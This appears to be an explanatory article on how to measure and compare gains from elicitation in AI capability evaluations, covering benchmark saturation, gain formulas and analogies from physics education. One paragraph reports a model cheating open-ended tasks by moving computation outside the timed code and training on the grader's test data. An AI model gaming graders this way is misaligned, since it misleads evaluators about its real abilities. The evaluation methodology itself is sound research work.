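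Biology testing has since moved further towards open-ended work, although Anthropic still counted the VCT among its CB-1 evaluations when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, teams of specialists wrote research plans with the model's help, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and gave no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Neither result is near the top of its scale. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have triggered its higher threshold, and doubts that the method would detect a sudden advance beforehand. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also used a long practical task, the simulated laboratory exercise described earlier.

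By April 2026, puzzle-style cybersecurity tests were largely saturated. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview saturated nearly all of the company's internal cyber tests and the external ones it knew of. CyberGym still had room for higher scores, and with 1,507 tasks its standard error at 83% was only about one point. Outside testers used simulated networks called cyber ranges. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of their private ranges, a corporate network attack that they estimated would take an expert over ten hours. It did not complete another range, which simulated industrial control systems, and it found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

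For autonomy, which mostly means AI research and software engineering, Anthropic no longer had a test that could rule out dangerous ability. Recent models had exceeded all but one of its thresholds. It stopped reporting research tasks scored between 0 and 1 because they no longer distinguished recent generations of models, but kept tasks with open-ended measures such as speed-up. It based its conclusion mainly on its staff's experience of using the model. Such evidence has no ceiling, but outsiders can't easily check it.

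### Repairs and what they cost

The obvious repair is to use harder questions. In May 2025 Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 42 problems from the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified, each of which should take an engineer more than an hour. The model solved 16.6 of them on average, or about 40%. By the formula above, 42 questions with a 40% success rate give about twice as much information as 100 questions at 95%. But hard questions take experts a long time to write and check, and the supply hasn't kept up with the models. When Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks on one scale in 2026, most were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the estimate of its ability had a wide margin of error.

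An easier option is to keep only the questions that the current model fails, but this concentrates the errors in the answer key. If a model scores 90% on a test of 100 questions and the key is wrong for four, all four will probably be among the ten that remain, so a perfect model would score only 60% on the new test. The current model's baseline on the new test is also zero by construction, though it will probably solve a few of the questions if it tries again. An evaluator who compares that zero with a later elicited score will therefore find a gain even if the technique does nothing. To avoid this, the evaluator can measure the baseline again with fresh runs, or select questions by how long they take humans, as Anthropic did with SWE-bench.

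Removing easy routes to success from a test can raise a model's score. Anthropic made its Firefox test harder by taking out the two bugs on which nearly all successes had depended. Mythos Preview stayed ahead of the older models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than on the original version. Anthropic inferred from a few transcripts that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the other bugs more thoroughly once those two were gone.

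In adaptive testing, the evaluator picks questions to suit each model. Hofmann and colleagues start with a rough estimate of the model's ability, ask the most informative question at that level, update the estimate and repeat until the budget runs out. They tested this method on models at successive stages of pretraining. With fifty times fewer questions, it gave steadier and more valid results than random selection on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With only ten questions per benchmark, it also tracked progress better than another selection method. The rank correlation between training stage and measured performance was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for the other method. Spagliardi and colleagues closely reproduced the rankings from full safety benchmarks with at least 80% fewer questions, wherever their target for agreement was attainable.

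Adaptive testing gives stronger models harder questions, so a weak model and a strong one may both get about half of them right. Gains then can't be measured by subtracting or dividing the percentages, and the evaluator has to compare ability estimates instead. These estimates depend on difficulty ratings from earlier results, which came from 102 models in Hofmann and colleagues' study. The ratings could be wrong for the elicited model. For instance, if the earlier models had no web access, a search tool could make factual questions much easier but reasoning questions hardly easier. Adaptive selection also can't find hard questions in a test that has none. A smaller, fixed set of informative questions, which Spagliardi and colleagues also tried, saves a similar amount of work and keeps the questions the same for every model.

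Evaluators can also lower scores by restricting the model to fewer tokens or less time. This is easy and restores differences between models that would all succeed eventually. However, it makes the test one of efficiency and penalises techniques that work by using more tokens, such as long reasoning. It's a poor repair for comparing generations of models, because the UK AI Security Institute found that newer models benefit most from high limits. It's also unsafe for deciding whether a model has reached a danger threshold, because attackers don't have to accept the same limit. The outside testers of Mythos Preview found its performance still rising at the highest token limit they used.

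Stricter scoring spreads out the scores of strong models. If the evaluator counts a task as solved only when the model succeeds ten times out of ten, a model with a 95% success rate per attempt scores 60% and one with 99% scores 90%, so a difference of 4 points becomes 30. The rule also creates a floor for weaker models, since one that succeeds half the time scores 0.1%. This kind of scoring measures reliability, which matters for an unattended agent but not for an attacker who can retry. It also doesn't always remove the ceiling, since Mythos Preview would still have scored 100% on Cybench.

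The last group of repairs replaces the percentage with an outcome that has no fixed maximum. In one of Anthropic's tasks, the model must make a piece of low-level code run as fast as possible. Opus 4.6 achieved a speed-up of 190 times in the standard scaffold and 427 times in an experimental one, so elicitation more than doubled the result. If the test had only checked for a speed-up of 4 times, both runs would have passed and the evaluator would have seen no gain. Where two setups both solve every task, the evaluator can instead compare the tokens or time used per success. These are better measures than price, which changes for commercial reasons.

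A speed-up has no built-in maximum, but equal ratios may not be equally hard to achieve. For this task, Anthropic equates a speed-up of 4 times with one hour of expert work, 200 times with 8 hours and 300 times with 40 hours. Going from 4 to 200, a factor of 50, therefore takes 7 more hours, while going from 200 to 300, a factor of 1.5, takes another 32. Hardware or random noise in the data may also impose a limit that nobody knows in advance. Cheating can also raise an open-ended score without limit. When asked to speed up language model training, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the part of the program that the grader timed. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded the trials in which it detected such problems and had people check the highest scores.

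### Keeping old and new scores comparable

All of these repairs change what a given score means. Suppose an older model gained 15 points from a technique on the original test, where its baseline was 60%, and a newer model gains 25 points on a harder replacement, where its baseline is 40%. The technique may work better on the newer model, or it may simply help more with the new questions. The two results can't show which is true, because no model took both tests.

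The best solution is to run the older model on the new test, with and without the technique, while that model is still available. If this isn't possible, the evaluator should keep some of the old questions in the new test, so that both models have answered them under the same conditions. The newer model must still fail some of these questions, or the ceiling will remain. An evaluator who expects a test to saturate should therefore introduce harder questions early, when current models still fail some of the old ones and already solve some of the new ones. Statistical models can then link the two tests through the shared results, but they need enough overlap. Anthropic warns that its combined capability index isn't directly comparable with the public version by the research group Epoch AI, partly because few models and tests connect the internal and external data.

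Shared questions help only if the testing conditions also stay the same. Between Anthropic's Cybench results for Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, the number of puzzles fell from 39 to 35, the company corrected its grader, and scoring changed from allowing 30 attempts to using single attempts. Mythos Preview was clearly better, since it reached 100% under the stricter attempt limit. But subtracting Opus 4's 56% from that 100% would not give the size of the improvement, because the two percentages measure different things.

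## Choosing a measure of gain

Once the test and the baseline are sound, an evaluator has a baseline score p and an elicited score q for each model, written here as fractions between 0 and 1. The evaluator can calculate the gain from p to q in several ways, and which of two models gained more can depend on the method, even when every score is exact. The evaluator has to choose a method based on something other than the scores, usually how successes and failures on the test relate to the harm in question.

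### Four measures and their limits

| Measure | Formula | Upper limit | Baseline near 0 | Baseline near 1 | Counting failures instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | q − p | 1 − p | Can approach 100 points | Close to zero | Same size, opposite sign |
| Relative gain | q/p | 1/p | Unstable; undefined at 0 | Close to 1 | Ranking can reverse |
| Normalised gain | (q − p)/(1 − p) | 1 | Close to the absolute gain | Unstable; undefined at 1 | Ranking can reverse |
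| Log-odds gain | ln[q/(1−q)] − ln[p/(1−p)] | None | Unstable; undefined at 0 | Unstable; undefined at 1 | Same size, opposite sign |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Evaluators often convert a log-odds gain to an odds ratio by taking its exponential, because "the odds rose by a factor of 2.7" is easier to read than "the log-odds rose by 0.98".

The last column of the table matters because an evaluator can describe any result by its successes or its failures. If a model's success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, its failure rate falls by only a quarter, from 80% to 60%. Normalised gain is this proportional fall in the failure rate, since (q − p)/(1 − p) equals 1 − (1 − q)/(1 − p). Relative gain is the proportional rise in the success rate, so the two measures may rank two models in opposite orders.

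The odds ratio combines both:

odds ratio = (q/p) × (1 − p)/(1 − q)

The odds ratio is the factor by which successes grew, multiplied by the factor by which failures shrank. When the scores before and after elicitation are both low, failures hardly change in proportion, so the odds ratio is close to the relative gain. When both scores are high, it mostly reflects the reduction in failures.

Two of the measures have problems near the top of the scale that their upper limits don't show. Normalised gain can't exceed 100%, but it can fall far below zero. A drop from 98% to 96% is a normalised gain of −100%, and a drop from 98% to 90% is −400%. Log-odds gain is infinite if the elicited score is perfect. A common fix adds 0.5 to the numbers of correct and incorrect answers for each score, but the result then depends on the number of questions. With this fix, a rise from 95% to 100% gives an odds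 ratio of about 12 on 100 questions and about 106 on 1,000.

### An older and a newer model compared

Suppose elicitation raises an older model's score from 20% to 40% and a newer model's from 80% to 92%. METR's scaffold work on GPT-4 is a real case for comparison.

| Scores | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Normalised gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, 20% to 40% | 20 points | 2.0 | 25% | 2.67 |
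| Newer model, 80% to 92% | 12 points | 1.15 | 60% | 2.88 |
| GPT-4 in METR's 2024 study, 30% to 38% | 8 points | 1.27 | 11% | 1.43 |

Elicitation matters less for the newer model when gain is measured in points or as relative gain, but much more when measured as normalised gain and slightly more in log-odds. The GPT-4 result is the smallest of the three on every measure except relative gain, where it is larger than the newer model's because GPT-4 started from a lower score.

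To match the older model's gain, the newer model would have needed an elicited score of 100% by absolute gain, 160% by relative gain, 85% by normalised gain or about 91% by log-odds gain. Its actual score of 92% is below the first two and above the others. Because no score can exceed 100%, an evaluator who chose absolute or relative gain could have known before the test that the newer model would not gain more than the older one.

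### Matching the measure to the harm

Percentage points suit a decision in which expected harm is proportional to the number of successes. If criminals make 1,000 attempts with each model and every success costs one victim the same sum, elicitation adds 200 victims with the older model and 120 with the newer one. The psychologists Rohrer and Arslan work through a similar conflict in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, using simulated data on 10,000 employees during a pandemic. A mentoring programme reduces the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The programme prevents 76% of resignations among remote workers but only 30% among on-site workers, and its effect in log-odds is also larger for remote workers. But a company that wants to keep as many people as possible should mentor on-site workers, because 100 places prevent about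 14 resignations among them, compared with about 3 among remote workers.

Ratios are useful when an attack consists of independent steps, because the overall chance of success is then the product of the chances at each step. Elicitation that raises the chance of success at one step from p to q multiplies the overall chance by q/p, whatever the chances at the other steps. An evaluator who can test only that step still learns the factor by which the risk has grown.

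The factor doesn't measure the amount of risk, however. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with the success rates in the example. The older model's chance of completing all five rises from 0.03% to 1%, a factor of 32. The newer model's rises from 33% to 66%, a factor of 2, but elicitation adds 33 percentage points of risk with the newer model and only 1 with the older. Anyone who multiplies ratios across a chain of steps should therefore convert the result into percentage points. The steps must also be close to independent. If one weakness causes a model to fail at several steps, multiplying the ratios exaggerates the effect of fixing it.

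Ratios also work for outcomes with no maximum, such as speed-ups, where normalised gain and log-odds gain are undefined. Partly for this reason, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio as the main measure of human uplift. Where people can't do a task at all without a model, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a flag for a new capability. But a small trial can't establish that the unassisted success rate is zero. If ten people all fail without the model, their true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, yet a single success in the assisted group would be flagged as a new capability.

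Normalised gain suits situations in which a model's failures protect people. For example, an intruder might use a model on a guarded network where the first failed action alerts the defenders. If each action succeeds independently with probability p, the average number of actions up to and including the first failure is 1/(1 − p). Elicitation raises this average from 5 to 12.5 for the newer model and from 1.25 to 1.67 for the older one. It always multiplies the average by 1/(1 − g), where g is the normalised gain, so removing 60% of failures makes the average 2.5 times as large from any baseline.

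That calculation relies on the failures being real, so errors in the answer key affect it, and they affect the newer model's result much more. If the key were wrong on 4% of the questions, the newer model's normalised gain would be 75% instead of 60%, while the older model's would be 26% instead of 25%.

Log-odds gain depends on a theory of why a model succeeds. In the simplest version:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ability − difficulty

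If elicitation adds a fixed amount to ability, the log-odds of success rise by that amount on every question, whether the model started at 20% or 80%. Log-odds are therefore the natural choice for judging whether a technique has the same effect on two models, or whether its effect will carry over to tasks of a different difficulty. The company in Rohrer and Arslan's example might reasonably switch to log-odds after the pandemic, because the programme's effect on underlying dissatisfaction becomes the better guide once the unusual pressure to quit on-site jobs has passed.

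The theory applies to single questions, but a test score is an average over many. If a model solves 95% of the easy half of a test and 5% of the hard half, it scores 50%. Adding 1 to the log-odds of every question raises the two rates to 98% and 13%, and the score to 55%. The log-odds of the total score rise by only 0.2, a fifth of the improvement on each question. Comparing log-odds gains from total scores is therefore safest when the questions are of similar difficulty.

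### The dispute over normalised gain in physics education

Physics teachers have far more data than AI evaluators, and they have argued about normalised gain for more than two decades. They give students a multiple-choice test of basic ideas, such as the Force Concept Inventory, before and after a course. In 1998 the physicist Richard Hake surveyed 62 courses with more than 6,000 students, whose starting scores varied widely. He compared the courses by normalised gain, which is a class's average gain divided by the largest gain it could have made. Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* gives the example of a class that goes from 44% to 63%. It gains 19 of a possible 56 points, so its normalised gain is 0.34.

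Psychologists had used the same formula since at least 1949, but Hake's survey made it standard in physics education. Courses with interactive teaching had much higher normalised gains than traditional lecture courses. The correlation between a course's normalised gain and its starting score was only 0.02, and Hake inferred that the measure could fairly compare classes with very different preparation.

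In 2005 Coletta and Phillips examined 38 interactive classes with 2,948 students and found that classes with higher starting scores tended to have higher normalised gains. But McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016), in *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, cite a large review of published results, which found no such correlation.

*A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) makes the most detailed case against normalised gain, using scores from 4,551 students in 89 courses at 17 institutions. The researchers preferred Cohen's d, which is the rise in the average score divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the students' scores. Normalised gain correlated with the starting score at 0.43, whereas the correlation for d was −0.11 and not statistically significant. The choice of measure also affected conclusions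 about fairness. Men began with higher scores in 41 of the 43 courses where men and women were compared. Normalised gain showed men learning more in 33 of these courses, but d did so in only about half. The researchers concluded that normalised gain is biased in favour of groups that start high, and they advised others to stop using it.

A correlation with the starting score doesn't prove bias, because well-prepared students may learn more from the same course. Nissen and colleagues describe prior achievement as a strong predictor of later achievement, so we might expect even a fair measure to show some correlation. Coletta and Steinert replied in 2020 that the analysis had left out students' general ability. They offered five examples that showed no bias when analysed carefully, and they considered d less informative about teaching. They wanted to keep normalised gain but read it alongside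 SAT scores or a test of scientific reasoning, since ability might affect a class's gain more than the teaching does.

Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024), in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, defended the measure as an estimate of a learning rate. They showed that random error in test scores can make individual normalised gains appear to depend on the starting score when the learning rate does not. This is a problem for studies of individual students, but it doesn't explain the positive correlations, because this kind of error pushes the correlation downwards. A student who makes lucky guesses on the first test starts with an inflated score and then seems to gain less.

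In *Beyond normalized gain*, Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024) tested the two measures in a better way, using 4,409 pairs of scores from nine years of one university's mechanics course. Spring students were better prepared than autumn students, although the course format was the same. A measure that corrected for preparation should have stayed roughly level from one semester to the next. Both normalised gain and d rose in spring and fell in autumn, so replacing one with the other would not have corrected for preparation.

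They also explained why normalised gain failed. If it is the same for everyone, final scores must follow a straight line:

final score = g + (1 − g) × starting score

The line ends at a perfect score on both tests. The university's students followed a curve, so the line predicted final scores that were too high for students who started with low scores and too low for those who started with high ones. This error could reverse a comparison between institutions. At another institution, students started at about 43.5% and finished at about 73%. That result looked better than the 62% the line predicted for such students in the university's course, but worse than the 76% implied by the curve. Christman and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had checked whether the line fit its data before reporting a normalised gain.

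AI evaluators can make the same check if they have enough models, by plotting elicited scores against baseline scores for one technique on one test. Points on a line parallel to the diagonal support absolute gain, and points on a line through the origin support relative gain. A line that ends at 100% on both axes supports normalised gain, and a symmetrical bow above the diagonal supports log-odds gain. Two models aren't enough, because curves of several shapes will pass close to any two points. Cohen's d is harder to use, because an evaluator with one model has no class of students whose spread could serve as the unit.

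### Averaging over tests

The average normalised gain over several benchmarks can also depend on how it is calculated, as physics education researchers have found with classes of students. They calculate a class's normalised gain either from the class's average scores or by averaging the students' individual gains. Bao (2006), in *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations*, showed that the two methods generally give different results. McKagan and colleagues report differences of up to 10%, and note that most published studies don't state which method they used.

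The difference can be much larger when only a few benchmarks are averaged. Suppose a technique raises a model's score from 40% to 70% on one test and lowers it from 98% to 96% on another. The normalised gains are 50% and −100%, which average −25%, because the two-point loss near the ceiling outweighs the 30-point gain. But the average score rises from 69% to 83%, which is a normalised gain of 45%. Calculating the gain from the average scores avoids this problem, although it gives most weight to the tests with the most room for improvement.

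Neither kind of average shows where the improvement occurred. Zu (2026) points out in *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum* that two classes can have the same normalised gain even if one improved evenly and most of the other's gain came from students with low starting scores. Zu ranks students by starting score and plots the share of the total gain that comes from each part of the ranking. An evaluator could do the same with groups of tasks, ranked by the model's baseline score on each. If nearly all of the gain came from tasks that the model already solved half the time, the result would be weak evidence that elicitation helps with tasks the model usually fails.

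### Performance gap recovered

Some AI researchers already use a form of normalised gain in which the top of the scale is another model's score. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could bring out the full abilities of a model more capable than themselves. As a substitute for people, the OpenAI team used small models to supervise large ones. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers and treated its score as the ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the resulting formula:

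performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (strong ceiling score − weak score)

The weak score is the small model's score, and the weak-to-strong score is the large model's score after training on the small model's labels. A result of 0 means the large model did no better than the small model, and 1 means it did as well as when trained on correct answers.

On 22 sets of language questions, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when trained by the smallest supervisor. A training change that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. In predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, ordinary fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10%.

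Using a measured ceiling makes sense for the last of these tasks, because people disagree about replies and no model could predict every choice. But the ceiling is only the best result from one training method. If a better method raised it, the performance gap recovered would fall even though the weakly supervised model had not changed.

The baseline is also different from that of an ordinary elicitation gain, because it is the supervisor's score rather than the large model's own score before training. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, and a large model scores 72% from a plain prompt, 68% after training on the supervisor's labels and 80% after training on correct answers. The performance gap recovered is 8/20, or 40%, but training on the supervisor's labels has left the large model 4 points below its prompted score. Burns and colleagues saw this kind of shortfall on chess puzzles, where some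 large models trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than models of the same size with no fine-tuning.

When the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling, the measure becomes unstable. Suppose the weak score is 88%, the ceiling is 90% and the weak-to-strong score is 89%, so the student has recovered half of the gap. On 1,000 questions, the standard error of the student's score is about 1 point. A chance variation of that size would move the result from 50% to about 0% or 100%. With a 30-point gap, it would move the result by only about 3 percentage points. Errors in the other two scores add more noise, and if they make the measured gap zero or negative, the result is meaningless.

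Physics education researchers have had a related argument. Burkholder, Walsh and Holmes (2020), in *Examination of quantitative methods for analyzing data from concept inventories*, argued that normalised gains across courses approximately follow a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are so common that the mean and standard deviation don't exist. Coletta (2023), in *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains*, disputed this. A Cauchy distribution can arise from dividing one noisy quantity by another that is often close to zero. Average scores in physics classes are usually far from 100%, which keeps the denominator of normalised gain well above zero. In AI evaluations, the denominator can be close to zero when the model is strong or the performance gap is small.

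A small gap can also make modest results look impressive. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found high recovery on an image-recognition benchmark when the supervisor was close to the strong model's ceiling of 0.74, and steadily lower recovery as the gap widened. Recovering 50% of a 2-point gap improves the score by only 1 point, while recovering 20% of a 40-point gap improves it by 8. Burns and colleagues plot accuracy next to the performance gap recovered, so readers can tell these cases apart.

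### What to report with any measure

An evaluator should always publish both p and q. Readers can calculate all four measures from the two scores, but they can't recover the scores from one measure. A relative gain of 2.0 could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 45% to 90%. Absolute and relative gain together determine the scores, since p = absolute gain ÷ (relative gain − 1), but rounding can cause a large error. For the newer model in the example, a gain of 12 points and a factor of 1.15 give the correct baseline of 80%. If the evaluator rounds the factor to 1.2, the formula gives 60%. For performance gap recovered, the report needs to include all three scores.

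The evaluator should report the number of questions, because a rise from 80% to 92% could be 3 more correct answers out of 25 or 60 more out of 500, and the larger test gives stronger evidence of a gain. The evaluator should also state how many attempts the model had at each question and how those attempts counted towards the score, for both the baseline and the elicited result.

If the model answered the same questions both times, the report should give the number of questions the model newly solved and the number it newly failed. McKagan and colleagues note that normalised gain hides new failures, which are common among students. On a test of 100 questions, a model gains 12 points if it newly solves 12 and newly fails none, or if it newly solves 20 and newly fails 8. The standard error of that gain is about 3.2 points in the first case and 5.2 in the second.

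Evaluators should report a confidence interval for the gain itself, because readers can't calculate it from separate intervals for the two scores without knowing how the results are paired. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a statistically non-significant result doesn't show that there was no effect. To claim that elicitation made no important difference, an evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference would be important and show that the whole interval lies below that threshold.

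Confidence intervals are no help in choosing between the measures. If the older and newer models in the example each took a test of 200 questions, and all four scores varied independently, the difference between their relative gains, on a logarithmic scale, would be about 3.2 standard errors in the older model's favour. The difference between their proportional reductions in failures would be about 2.2 standard errors in the newer model's favour. An evaluator could report either difference as statistically significant, and a larger test would strengthen both results. It is therefore best to name the main measure, and the reason for choosing it, before seeing the scores. Rohrer and Arslan recommend presenting results on several scales when more than one is defensible.

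All of this fits in a few lines. For the newer model, a report might state that the score rose from 80% to 92% on 200 questions with one attempt each, a gain of 12 points with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 18, and that the model newly solved 30 questions and newly failed 6.

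## When scores cannot show whether gains grew or shrank

An evaluator can report every score in full and still be unable to tell whether elicitation helps newer models less. The claim that it does describes an interaction, in which the effect of one factor (elicitation) depends on another (the model's generation). Some interactions disappear when the unit changes. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two improvements differ in minutes but are equal in km/h. Minutes are the right unit for a driver who wants to arrive early, but an evaluator comparing improvements in ability doesn't know which unit is right.

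### The unknown curve between ability and score

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus explained the difficulty to memory researchers in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978). They measure how often people answer correctly but want to draw conclusions about something hidden, such as the quality of the information a person has stored. Usually they know only that better information produces more correct answers, so the curve linking the two could have any rising shape. Loftus imagined an experiment that tests recall after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions, with scores falling further in one than in the other. Four curves could all produce the same scores. On two of them, people forgot faster in the condition with the larger fall, on another they forgot equally fast in both, and on the last they forgot more slowly in the condition with the larger fall.

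AI test scores have the same weakness. Suppose elicitation raises an older model's score from 30% to 45% and a newer model's from 50% to 60%. The older model gains more on all four measures in the previous section, and none of the scores is near a limit. But the test might contain many questions of almost equal difficulty that are just too hard for the older model at baseline. A slight improvement in ability would then let the older model answer all of them, adding 15 points to its score. If the next questions are much harder, the newer model might need a large improvement to add 10. Wagenmakers and colleagues treat ceiling and floor effects as symptoms of this more general problem.

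Knowing something about the shape of the curve relating scores to ability can help. If scores rise more and more slowly as ability increases, and the model that is already ahead gains more points, it must also have gained more ability. If it gains fewer points, the flattening curve might be the cause, so the result is ambiguous. Knowing that the curve flattens therefore doesn't help confirm the usual claim that newer models gain less. Many test scores probably follow an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, and Loftus showed that knowing only this is no better than knowing only that the curve rises.

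### A proof for two models

Call the older model's baseline and elicited scores a and b, and the newer model's c and d. Suppose that elicitation raises both models' scores (b > a and d > c) and that the newer model leads both without and with elicitation (c > a and d > b). Some order-preserving change of scale then makes the two gains equal:

1. The lowest score is a, because b and c are both higher. The highest is d, because b and c are both lower.
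2. Give a the new value 0 and d the new value 3. Give the lower of b and c the value 1 and the higher one the value 2, or give both 1.5 if they are equal. This keeps all four scores in their original order.
3. If b is lower than c, the older model gains 1 − 0 = 1 and the newer model gains 3 − 2 = 1.
4. If c is lower than b, the older model gains 2 − 0 = 2 and the newer model gains 3 − 1 = 2. If b and c are equal, both models gain 1.5.

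A difference between gains that disappears in this way is called a removable interaction. The difference can also change direction. If d is 4 instead of 3, the newer model's gain is larger, and if d is 2.5, it is smaller. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) includes a similar proof by Geoffrey Iverson.

No order-preserving rescaling can equalise the two models' gains if their scores move in opposite directions or if the models swap ranks. If elicitation raises the older model's score and lowers the newer model's, the older model improves and the newer one declines on every such scale. If the newer model leads at baseline but trails after elicitation, the older model gains more on every such scale because it started lower and finished higher.

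If elicitation improves the older model and leaves the newer model's ability exactly unchanged, changing the scale can't remove the difference between their gains. But a test rarely has enough questions to establish that a change is exactly zero, and near a ceiling two different abilities can easily produce the same score. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore put results with tied scores in a separate borderline category.

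When a technique helps one model and hurts another, it can be unclear whether it helps on average. Suppose a prompt raises one model's score from 40% to 50% and lowers another's from 95% to 90%. The average score rises by 2.5 points, but the average log-odds fall by about 0.17. Garcia-Marques and colleagues show that in any two-by-two comparison like this one, rescaling can remove the smallest of three effects: the average effect of each factor and their interaction.

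### How often researchers overlook the problem

Most published comparisons of gains across generations involve removable interactions, because newer models usually outscore older ones in every condition and researchers mostly publish techniques that raise scores. Comparisons across model sizes have the same form. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that prompts written by GPT-4o improved the performance of three sizes of Llama 3.1 by 7.88%, 5.33% and 3.95%, with the smallest model gaining most. Because all three gains are positive, some rescaling would make them equal if the larger models also scored higher both with and without the prompts. This is true for any number of models when there are only two conditions and the models keep the same order in both.

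Psychologists seldom take account of Loftus's 1978 warning. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, the results of three invented experiments, each with a conclusion about a mental process, and asked whether they agreed and why. Only four recognised the removable interaction, even though the researchers had recruited some of the 100 at a seminar on formal models, where awareness should have been above average. The researchers also checked 14 introductory statistics textbooks and found no mention of the problem. In a year's issues of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, they found 66 statistically significant two-by-two interactions, of which only four were clearly nonremovable.

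Collecting more data can make the error more likely. In *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) generated 10,000 artificial data sets for each of many settings, with sample sizes from 250 to 1,000. In one group of simulations, two factors affected the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with no true interaction between them. The researchers analysed the outcomes with an ordinary linear model, which works in percentage points. The rate of false interactions was the expected 5% when the outcome occurred half the time. It was higher at every sample size when the outcome occurred more than 75% of the time and both factors had strong effects, and it rose as samples got larger. The rate stayed at 5% when the analysis used log-odds.

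The same thing could happen in an AI evaluation. Suppose a technique adds 1 to the log-odds of success for both models, and the newer model starts 1 ahead:

| Older model's scores | Newer model's scores | Gains in points |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 50% to 73% | 23 and 23 |
| 73% to 88% | 88% to 95% | 15 and 7 |

In the second row, an evaluator who calculated each score from 100 independent questions would find a statistically significant difference between the gains in points about 21% of the time. With 1,000 questions per score, this rises to about 96%. The difference in points is real, but it does not mean that the technique improved the newer model's ability less.

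These interactions count as false only because the calculations assume that effects add up in log-odds. If effects added up in percentage points, an analysis in log-odds would produce false interactions instead. Domingue and colleagues cite a depression study in which genetic risk and trauma interacted significantly in a linear analysis but not in a logistic one, which uses log-odds. The data alone couldn't show which scale was right.

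### The Prompting Inversion

A real reversal would avoid this problem, and *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) reports a possible one called "Prompting Inversion". Khan tested OpenAI models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three prompts. The plain prompt contained only the problem, and another asked the model to reason step by step. A constraining prompt, which Khan calls Sculpting, also asked for step-by-step work but restricted the model to the numbers and relationships in the problem, without outside common sense.

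| Model and number of problems | Plain | Step by step | Constraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

On the full set, GPT-5 got 79 problems wrong with the plain prompt and 79 with the constraining prompt, a tie near the top of the scale. The constraining prompt's gain over the plain prompt fell from 9 points on GPT-4o to zero on GPT-5. The reversal appears only when the step-by-step prompt is the baseline. The constraining prompt scored 4 points higher than the step-by-step prompt on GPT-4o and 2.36 points lower on GPT-5.

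The loss on GPT-5 is fairly well supported. A ceiling can erase a gain but can't turn it into a loss. The constraining prompt led to 31 more wrong answers than the step-by-step prompt (79 against 48), a difference of at least 2.7 standard errors however many problems GPT-5 got wrong under both prompts. Some of the loss may reflect ambiguous wording, though. One problem describes a phone as "two times older" than another, which means twice as old according to the answer key. The constraining prompt pushed GPT-5 towards the more literal reading, three times as old.

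The gain on GPT-4o is much weaker evidence, because 4 points on 100 problems is only four problems. Even if the constraining prompt fixed four errors and caused none, chance would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. In one of Khan's examples of the step-by-step prompt failing on GPT-4o, the model reaches the correct answer. The grading program may also have favoured the constraining prompt, since it searched first for the words "Final Answer:", which only that prompt requested. Khan ran each prompt once per problem and gives no confidence intervals. The newer model's identity is also in doubt, because the paper lists it as a GPT-5 preview dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

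The Prompting Inversion is therefore plausible but not established. Running GPT-4o on all 1,317 problems would be a good test. If its 4-point gain held up, it would amount to about 53 problems, which chance could not easily explain.

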